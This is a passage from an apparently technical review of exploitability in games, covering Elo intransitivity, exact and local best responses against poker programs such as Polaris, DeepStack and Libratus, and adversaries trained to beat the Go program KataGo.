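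Lanctot and colleagues cite the chess study as evidence that human play violates transitivity in the very game for which Elo designed his ratings. But the evidence is weaker than a billion games might suggest, for several reasons:

- Neighbouring rating bands are almost equally strong, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead. Some of the cycles in the middle may be noise.
- When two bands had no games against each other, both teams filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts. Elo predictions on their own can never form a cycle. Gaps are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, so this step may make the top look narrower than it is.
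- Each band averages over many people. If one amateur had a peculiar style that beat grandmasters, the amateur's results would disappear into the average of the band.

*Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) counts trios of two professional players and a common opponent. About 12.4% of these trios formed a cycle in the men's game and 13.9% in the women's. If coin tosses decided every match, the figure would be 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of results among three players are cycles. Professional tennis is therefore far from random, but cycles still occur among top players. Some of them are probably due to chance, since many pairs of players have met only a few times.

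Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games lie on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. They note that researchers consider chess, shogi and Go mostly transitive, and they describe StarCraft II as highly nontransitive. They add that even in games with known cycles, transitivity still seems to hold among many of the players, which helps explain why Elo ratings work as well as they do.

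Li and colleagues also looked for cycles among stronger Xiangqi players. They trained a program with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games, and report that three successive versions formed a cycle with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. If the pair with the 54% result played only 100, its true win rate could be from about 44% to 64%, so the cycle could be due to chance.

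### Does a narrow top make the best agents hard to exploit?

In the spinning-top model, few strategies at the top form cycles, so one might infer that hardly anything can beat an agent there. If so, a high rating would be a reasonable substitute for measuring exploitability.

The first problem is that strategies in a small layer can still be highly exploitable. Rock, Paper and Scissors form a layer of only three strategies, yet each loses every game to one of the others. A narrow layer may make an exploiter harder to find, but the exploiter can win just as often as in a wide one.

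The samples also leave out the opponents that matter most, those that specialise in beating one particular player. Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game agents played to win or to lose in general, and almost no human players specialise in this way either. The AlphaStar league is an exception, since some of its members trained against its main agents.

A small example shows how much a missing exploiter can matter. Suppose a champion program, a professional, an amateur and a novice are ranked so that each always beats everyone below. Nash clustering then produces four clusters of one. If we add an adversary that always beats the program and always loses to everyone else, the program beats the professional, the professional beats the adversary and the adversary beats the program. The equilibrium therefore gives each of these three a probability of one third. The amateur and the novice both average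 −1/3 against this mixture.

| Cluster | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First | Champion program | Champion program, professional, adversary |
| Second | Professional | Amateur |
| Third | Amateur | Novice |
| Fourth | Novice | None |

The adversary loses even to the novice, yet adding it triples the size of the top cluster. A small top cluster in a sample may only mean that the sample contains no strategy of this kind.

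Similarity among the sampled agents can hide cycles too. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, describe each agent by a list of traits, such as the parameters of its strategy, and assume that results change smoothly as the traits change. When agents x and y are similar, the advantage of x over y is approximately

r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y)

where r is a rating and c is a term that can produce cycles. If the differences between agents shrink by half, the rating gaps also shrink by about half, but c shrinks to about a quarter. Among near-copies, the ratings therefore decide almost every result and the cycles disappear. Strong programs that learned the same game by similar methods may look orderly for this reason, even if very different strategies could beat them. Cebra and Strang mention earlier work that found cycles in Go by training agents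 to be diverse as well as strong.

This result has an exception, in which cycles need not vanish as players approach perfect play. Near some equilibria, no small change of traits gives an advantage, so r is almost flat and c can matter as much as the ratings. Cycles can then persist however similar the agents become. This can happen when the equilibrium lies in the interior of the space of traits, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy mixes all three signs.

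Wang and colleagues raise a more direct objection from full-sized Go. They note that, according to Czarnecki and colleagues, games like Go should become more transitive as skill increases, so comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. But Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo and loses to most amateurs, even though KataGo beats human professionals. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, even a novice on the team, Tony Wang, beat the adversary convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

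KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and some amateurs have beaten KataGo, so these results form a cycle. Under the strict version of the hypothesis, everyone in this cycle belongs to the same layer. Either Go's top layer includes some amateurs and is hardly narrow, or KataGo is not in the top layer.

Supporters of the hypothesis can accept the second option. The spinning top describes all possible strategies, including near-perfect ones that nobody has found, and it becomes narrow only close to the equilibrium. KataGo may still be in the wide middle, far above every human on average but far below perfect play. Wang and colleagues themselves give a reason to think so when they write that KataGo must have weak spots because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. Training against adversaries does not easily remove these weaknesses. According to *Iterated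 adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, an agent trained this way for nine rounds still lost 81% of its games to a new attack when it used a modest amount of search. With eight times as much search, it lost only 4%.

Win rates against humans do not measure how exploitable an agent is. Li and colleagues' Xiangqi program, JiangJun, won 99.41% of its games against people on WeChat, so the humans won at most 0.59%. An opponent trained to approximate a best response to JiangJun won 8.41% of its games, at least fourteen times as often as the humans did. The same kind of opponent won 25.53% against a standard AlphaZero program. These figures suggest that JiangJun is less exploitable than the AlphaZero program, but a better-trained opponent might win more often against either.

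This reply preserves the hypothesis, but it makes the inference from high rank to low exploitability circular. The narrow top implies that an agent is nearly unexploitable only if the agent is close to the equilibrium. A high rank among sampled players can't establish that; it takes evidence of low exploitability, which is the conclusion being argued for.

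## What did poker show, where the worst case can be computed?

Since 2011, researchers have been able to measure a program's exploitability exactly in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, by calculating how much a best response would win from the program. This isn't possible in most popular games. Many of the programs they measured had also played in competitions, and one had beaten professionals, so we can compare their match results with their worst cases.

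In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. In the limit version, all bets have a fixed size. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. This makes the game so much larger that researchers cannot compute a full best response and can only find lower bounds on exploitability.

### Calculating an exact best response

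In the standard calculation, we take a program's complete strategy and work backwards from every way a hand can end. At each ending, we calculate the average winnings for each set of cards we could hold, giving more weight to the cards the program would have been likely to play this way. At each of our decisions, we choose the best action for the cards we hold. At the program's decisions and at each deal, we add up the values of everything that could follow. The total at the start of the hand is what a best response wins on average.

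This visits every state of the game only once, but limit hold'em has about 9.17 × 10^17 states. A computer that handled three billion states per second would need ten years. Johanson and colleagues reduced the time to just over a day with four changes:

1. They went through the game from the viewpoint of a spectator who sees the bets and the public cards but neither player's hand. The program can't see our cards, so its behaviour is the same whichever of up to 1,326 hands we hold. One set of probabilities for the program's cards therefore serves all of our hands. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
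2. They sorted the hands by strength before comparing them at the end. To find the value of a hand, it is enough to know the total probability of weaker hands and of stronger ones, with a correction for cards that both players cannot hold at once. This step became 7.7 times faster.
3. They merged deals that differ only in the suits, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. They divided the rest of the work into 24,570 independent parts and ran them on 72 processors.

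None of these shortcuts changes the result, so the figures are exact apart from rounding.

### Competition programs

A program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand). It gives up the big blind in half of its hands and the small blind, half as large, in the other half. By comparison, a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues also calculated the exploitability of other trivial programs.

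| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Call or raise, with equal probability | 2,407 |
| Always raise | 3,698 |

They then tested seven entrants to the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the programs' developers. Most such programs rely on abstraction, in which developers group similar hands and solve a smaller game that treats all hands in a group as the same. A common way to solve it is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that gradually shifts towards the actions that would have paid better in earlier games. The program then uses this solution in real poker.

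The competition had two main events. Rockhopper won the instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest entrant each round, and PULPO won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants. Johanson's doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), adds the results against PULPO to the original table.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Result against PULPO (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
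|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | −3 | +2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | −1 | +9 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | +1 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | +7 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | −32 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 0 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | −125 | 422 |

Rockhopper won its event although it was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven programs, won the bankroll event partly by winning more from weak opponents. For example, it won 125 mbb/h from Littlerock, while Rockhopper won 77. Johanson and colleagues concluded that better worst-case performance does not always bring better tournament results.

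Across all seven programs, low exploitability and a good result against Rockhopper still have a rank correlation of about 0.7, mainly because Littlerock and GS6 did badly on both. The other five programs were within 9 mbb/h of each other against Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. In 2012, Slumbot won both events and, at 91 mbb/h, was also the least exploitable of the four programs that Johanson tested that year.

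### Why the less exploitable strategy can lose the match

Johanson's thesis includes a more controlled comparison between strategies that use the same groups of hands. Ordinary CFR trains both players inside the simplified game. A variant called CFR-BR trains the simplified strategy against an opponent that can tell all hands apart and plays best responses in most of the game. CFR-BR therefore converges to the least exploitable strategy that the groups allow.

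With one set of groups, CFR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 305 mbb/h, and CFR-BR produced one with an exploitability of 93 mbb/h. Yet the CFR-BR strategy lost to the CFR strategy by about 25 mbb/h. With another set, the exploitabilities were 289 and 61 mbb/h, and the CFR-BR strategy lost by about 18 mbb/h.

The CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, so no strategy that uses the same groups can beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up a little against such opponents to lose less to opponents outside the simplified game. A match between the two contains only situations where this protection costs money. The result is also consistent with the exploitability figures, since a strategy with an exploitability of 93 mbb/h can lose up to that much to some opponent.

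The same experiments show that longer self-play training can make a strategy more exploitable. With the first set of groups, the exploitability of the CFR strategy in real poker fell to 277 mbb/h in the first hours of processor time, then rose to 305 while the algorithm was still getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting to the simplified game.

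### Polaris, which beat professionals

In 2008, the University of Alberta's program Polaris became the first to defeat professional poker players in a meaningful match. It had five strategies and switched between them depending on how its opponent played. One, Pink, approximated an equilibrium. The developers made the others more aggressive by changing the payoffs slightly during training.

| Component | Change to the payoffs in training | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
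|---|---|---|
| Orange | 7% more for every win | 227 |
| Peach | 7% more for a win when the opponent folds | 228 |
| Pink | None | 235 |
| Red | 7% change to losses at showdown | 257 |
| Green | 7% changes to losses at showdown and to wins by a fold | 264 |

Surprisingly, the changes made the strategies slightly less exploitable. Exploitability was lower for Orange and Peach than for Pink, and lower for Red and Green than for an unmodified strategy with the same groups of hands (267). Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that come from grouping hands.

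The match had six rounds of 500 hands. In each round, two professionals played separate copies of Polaris with the same cards but in opposite seats, which cancels out part of the luck. The team included Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best heads-up limit player in the world. Polaris won three rounds, lost two and drew one.

Polaris won an average of about 33 mbb/h in chips over all six rounds, only about one standard error above zero, so luck could easily explain it. Johanson later reanalysed five of the rounds with a method that removes more of the luck, partly by counting the results Polaris would have had with other cards it could have held. With this method, the average for those rounds was about 61 mbb/h, more than four standard errors above zero, so Polaris very probably deserved its victory.

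A best response to Orange, Polaris's least exploitable component, would win 227 mbb/h, roughly four to seven times the rate at which Polaris beat the professionals, depending on which estimate we use. The comparison is imperfect because the table treats each component as a fixed strategy. An adversary who knew which component was in use could win at least 227 mbb/h on average, but one who had to guess might win less. Johanson and colleagues also think an adversary without the complete strategy would be unlikely to reach such figures.

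The professionals had little chance to find a best response. None of them played more than 1,500 hands. The standard deviation is usually about five big blinds per hand, so the average result over 1,500 hands has a standard error of about 130 mbb/h. Even someone who had found a best response by chance would have had trouble distinguishing its winnings from luck.

### From superhuman to solved

Johanson describes two milestones for a game-playing program. The first is to beat the best humans, and the second is to solve the game, so that no opponent can beat the program on average. In limit hold'em, Polaris reached the first in 2008 and its successor Cepheus reached the second in 2015.

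| Year | Strategy | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Polaris's five components | 227 to 264 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 104 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR with the 2011 groups of hands | 37 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR with far more detailed groups | 27 |
| 2015 | Cepheus | 0.986 |

The developers had hoped that finer groups of hands would eventually be enough, but exploitability fell too slowly. For Cepheus, they stopped grouping hands and ran a faster variant of CFR on the whole game. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

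Cepheus is still slightly exploitable, so its developers needed a threshold for calling the game solved. They imagined a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best response. This person plays about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of five big blinds per hand, luck moves the lifetime average by at least

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb/h,

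in the program's favour one time in 20. If the program's exploitability is below this figure, it has at least a one-in-20 chance of being ahead even after a lifetime of perfect play against it. At 0.986 mbb/h, Cepheus meets this standard, and its developers call the game "essentially" solved.

Exploitability fell by a factor of more than 200 after a program had already beaten top professionals. Matches against people could hardly have measured this progress. Johanson predicts that most of the later competition programs would also beat top human players, including those still far from solving the game.

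### Lower bounds in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so even the accelerated calculation is infeasible. For years, researchers could only compare programs by letting them play each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced Local Best Response (LBR), a substitute for a best response that takes little computation. LBR needs the probabilities with which the tested program chooses its actions.

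LBR starts by assigning equal probability to every hand the program could hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if the program always raises with a pair of aces, a call rules out that hand.

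To choose its own action, LBR looks only one action ahead. It assumes that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. Folding is worth zero. Let w be LBR's chance of winning at showdown and c the amount it must pay to call. Then

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

For a bet or raise of a, let f be the probability that the program folds, and w′ LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold:

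value of betting = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call and LBR considers a bet of 10. The program would fold 60% of its possible hands, and LBR would win 30% of the time against the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 big blinds. If LBR would win 48% of the time after a check, checking is worth 4.8, so LBR bets.

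LBR's choices form a legal strategy, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in the 2016 no-limit event. That year's top three programs had beaten one another by less than 24 mbb/h, but LBR beat the programs it was tested against by far larger margins.

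| Program | Won by LBR without betting (mbb/h) | Won by LBR in its best setting (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Against a worst-case opponent, each of the four programs would have lost more than four times as much as it would by folding every hand. Even when LBR could only call or fold, it won at least eight times the 50 mbb/h that professionals aim for. A human opponent would probably win much less, because LBR knows the program's exact probabilities and a person wouldn't. But these losses show that a result of a few mbb/h against another program is a poor guide to the worst case.

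Most of the losses came from grouping hands. LBR won several big blinds per hand even when it used only bet sizes already included in the programs' simplified games. All the top programs grouped hands in some way, which may be why their matches against each other were so close.

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet LBR won about 700 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1, using the setting that was worst for each program. This suggests that Slumbot was the more exploitable of the two, but doesn't prove it, because both figures are lower bounds and a better opponent might find more to exploit in Act1. Baby Tartanian8, which won the competition, was not tested because its developers could not support the evaluation in time, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable.

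### When Local Best Response finds nothing

LBR can miss a large part of a program's exploitability. We can check this with a program that always calls, because we can work out its exploitability by hand. The best response waits until all the cards are on the table, then bets all 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it put in all its chips as soon as it was a slight favourite. When it had to wait until the last two betting rounds, it won 49.

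The same greedy play affects LBR's results against serious programs. LBR won 3,763 mbb/h from Slumbot when restricted to checking or calling in the first two rounds, but only 763 mbb/h when it could choose from 56 actions in every round. The extra options reduced the lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability to about a fifth of its size.

LBR can lose even to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested a very large strategy called Full Cards, which distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. If the opponent is limited to the same actions, the game is small enough to compute a best response exactly, and it wins 90 mbb/h. LBR, using the same four actions, lost 536 mbb/h. Someone who saw only LBR's loss might have concluded that Full Cards had no weakness.

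Full Cards was much more exploitable when its opponent could use unfamiliar bet sizes. It had to treat each one as a size it had prepared for, and LBR then won 2,403 mbb/h. A positive result from LBR is solid evidence of weakness, but a negative one may only mean that LBR did not look far enough ahead or had the wrong actions available.

### DeepStack

Abstraction-based programs were still behind professionals in no-limit hold'em in 2015, when a team of professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb/h. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) instead recomputes its strategy at each decision, looking only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what comes later.

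In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. After a correction for luck, DeepStack won 486 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), with a margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands each. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and was probably ahead of the eleventh.

This pool of players may not have been strong. Two of the eleven lost more than 1,000 mbb/h, which is worse than folding every hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), which the makers of the rival program Libratus co-wrote, describes the professionals as non-elite and points out that DeepStack never defeated the earlier top programs.

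Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with LBR, which lost between 383 and 775 mbb/h in the four main settings. Since LBR also lost to Full Cards in two of these settings, this doesn't establish that DeepStack's exploitability is low, but it does rule out some weaknesses. The setting that won 2,403 mbb/h from Full Cards lost 775 to DeepStack, so DeepStack handles unusual bet sizes far better. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs, or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search. Training an exploiter is one such search.

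DeepStack's method also comes with a theorem. If the neural network's estimates are off by less than ε and each decision uses T rounds of calculation, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, gives a more detailed version, in which the bound grows with the number of decisions the program has to make. But the theorem gives no figure for the DeepStack that played the professionals. To play at human speed, that program considered only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. The theorem also needs a limit on the network's error in every situation that matters, and they measured its average error on randomly generated situations. Nobody therefore has an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability.

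### Libratus, whose developers repaired it during the match

In January 2017, Libratus beat four top specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands. This was a stronger group of opponents than DeepStack had faced, and a much longer match for each of them. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who developed the program at Carnegie Mellon University, describe its three parts:

- The blueprint is a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game, with a lot of detail in the first two betting rounds and much less in the last two.
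- Subgame solving replaces the blueprint later in a hand. Libratus calculates a more detailed strategy for the situation at hand, and calculates it again whenever the opponent makes a bet that the simplified game didn't include.
- The self-improver adds to the blueprint over the course of the match.

The self-improver worked between match days. The blueprint contained only some of the possible bet sizes. A program can respond to other sizes by rounding them to the nearest one it has prepared for, but an opponent can look for sizes at which this rounding produces bad decisions. The game is too large to prepare for every size in advance, so Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose which missing branches to add, then calculated a strategy for each.

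These repairs make the result harder to interpret, because a weakness the professionals discovered could disappear before they had won much from it. The match is good evidence that Libratus with its nightly repairs was better than these four players. It is weaker evidence about any single version of the strategy, because nobody had 20 days to attack a frozen copy. The repairs also targeted the parts of the game that these opponents had explored, so a weakness that none of them had come near would have remained in the blueprint.

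Libratus, like DeepStack, has a theoretical guarantee that does not give a figure for its exploitability. Brown and Sandholm compare its strategy with the least exploitable one that differs from the blueprint only in the later situations that Libratus solves again. If the estimates of what the opponent can win in those situations are off by at most Δ, Libratus's strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that one. The theorem does not limit weaknesses in the early part of the blueprint, which both strategies share.

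In subgame solving, too, match results and worst-case performance favored different methods. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. An opponent can exploit this assumption by playing differently, so the method is called unsafe. Safe methods, which prevent this, had existed for three years before Libratus, but according to Brown and Sandholm, developers didn't use them because they did significantly worse than unsafe ones in head-to-head play. Libratus used an improved safe method. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) measured exploitability directly and found that one of the improved methods, Reach-Maxmargin, was less exploitable than both the older safe method and the unsafe one. These measurements apply to the methods and don't include the errors of Libratus's full blueprint.

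Later work still relies on matches for the full game and exact calculations for small ones. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* reports that its method, which needs far less computation, defeated earlier top programs, but this is again a result against a pool of opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly for the miniature games Kuhn and Leduc poker. For larger poker games, it describes a training method in which an agent plays against a fixed-size pool that keeps only its past versions with the highest Elo ratings. This rule could drop a version that is hard to exploit but wins little against the others, just as it would have dropped Johanson's CFR-BR strategies in favor of the more exploitable strategies that beat them.

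## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Go is far too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, and Local Best Response relies on features of poker that Go lacks. Wang and colleagues instead trained opponents to beat KataGo, to find out how badly a strong Go program could lose. They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their best opponent beat KataGo in almost every game, but it plays so badly that a novice can beat it.

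### How strong KataGo is

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for their stones and the empty territory they surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws.

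KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, KataGo also searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Without search, KataGo chooses its move directly from the network's probabilities.

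Wang and colleagues estimated where KataGo would stand on a rating list of professionals, on which the best human had 3845 points:

1. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The team assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, which puts it at about 4245 or higher.
2. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, at 4395. The best KataGo network of 2019 was slightly better still with the same number of visits, so the team gave it 4395 as well.
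3. A KataGo network from 2022, playing without search, came out 1,657 points lower. Its rating of 2738 is that of a weak professional.
4. With 512 visits per move, the 2022 network gained 1,762 points and reached 4500, more than 600 points above the best human.

This calculation adds rating differences from separate sets of games, so it assumes, as the team acknowledges, that strength is transitive among strong players. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the margin is large, and KataGo used at least 4,096 visits in the most important experiments.

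### Training against a frozen copy

In self-play, an agent learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues used a variant they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it is trained to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and used it against a replica of AlphaZero.

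The adversary also searches differently. A program like KataGo predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo would move, the adversary instead runs KataGo's network and samples a reply from its move probabilities. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

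These predictions are exact only when KataGo plays without search. The adversary could also simulate KataGo's search, but this would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The team therefore used the predictions that ignored search in most experiments, even against a KataGo that searched deeply, and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights, so it would have lost every early game against the full program and learned very little. It therefore trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever it won often enough. After it reached the newest network, it played against KataGo with gradually more search.

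An attacker could beat KataGo often by training a better Go program, so a high win rate alone would not have shown that KataGo had a specific weakness. The researchers therefore also measured how much computation the adversary needed and tested whether it could beat other opponents.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary would have taken about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

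This adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves stray stones in the large area KataGo controls. Human players would call these stones dead, because KataGo could capture them whenever it needed to. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules of these games, a computer scores the board as it stands, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no opposing stones. The stray stones therefore prevent most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary still gets points for its corner.

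In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed too early in 247 and lost all 247. After its last move, its network predicted an average win of about 134 points, although KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

Human players would have scored these games as wins for KataGo, because after both sides pass, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, among others, and was set to use them in the match. They had also switched off its optional features for passing more like a human. Exploitability is always relative to a particular set of rules, so these losses count only under the computer rules.

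The pass attack is still weak evidence that KataGo is exploitable in serious use, because it works only when KataGo searches very little. The adversary could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

The team also found a simple patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original and won all 1,000 of its games against the pass adversary. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both players should pass. The patched program had to move in these positions, and another adversary learned to set them up, though it lost to the unpatched program.

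### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary learned a different strategy, which also worked against the original KataGo and against a lot of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
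| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

The adversary wins these games by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones, so the result doesn't depend on how the players score dead stones. The Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game:

1. At move 20, the adversary begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, this group is dead.
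2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo often plays elsewhere.
4. At move 189, the adversary closes the last way out and can no longer fail to capture the ring. KataGo could have saved it until then with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

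For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wu suspects that the network, in effect, goes round the ring and counts the same liberties several times, so it greatly overestimates the ring's safety.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the team's estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version from the same run, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

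More search helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary sets traps that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits. Even ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

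When the players alternate colours, these win rates give lower bounds on KataGo's exploitability, which can be at most 1. The adversary wins 95.7% of its games against the patched program and loses 4.3%, so its average payoff is 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914. At ten million visits, the bound for the original program is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. This bound is less certain because it comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

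### What rating should the adversary have?

For a month, anyone could play the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Kyu numbers fall as players improve, and a strong club player is around 1 kyu.

Against KataGo alone, its rating would be very different. A score of 95.7% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log10(0.957/0.043) ≈ 539 points.

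Adding this to KataGo's estimated rating of 4500 gives the adversary a rating of about 5040, almost 1,200 points above the best human. This figure is cautious, because the 4500 estimate was for 512 visits and KataGo had 4,096. The Elo formula then predicts that the best human would win about one game in 1,000 against the adversary, but ordinary amateurs beat it.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can put all three in the right order. The adversary's win rate shows how well it plays against KataGo, but not how good it is at Go in general.

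Many enthusiasts and professionals had also been practising against KataGo and analysing their games with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Large rings of stones are rare in normal games, so players would have had little chance to discover the problem even over a very large number of games.

### Attacks on other programs, and attacks by people

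The cyclic adversary also won some games against programs it had not played in training. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), although it still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The rates are also only lower bounds on how often an adversary could win, and probably poor ones, because the team did not train an adversary against either program.

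People have done much better with the same idea. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or computer.

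Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. According to Wang and colleagues, other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The weakness therefore affects more than one network, and a person can exploit it by understanding the plan and adapting it to the program's moves, without memorising a sequence.

The human attackers needed more skill than the trained adversary. Pelrine, a strong player, had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game. But in ordinary play he would have no realistic chance against these programs, let alone after giving them a nine-stone handicap.

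### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against the newest network without search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits.

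In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries and compared the compute used to train the adversary with the compute used to train the victim. A copy of the victim would win half of its games against the victim and take 100% of the victim's training compute, so an adversary that wins more often with much less compute has probably found a specific weakness.

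| Defended program | New adversary | Victim's visits | Win rate | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
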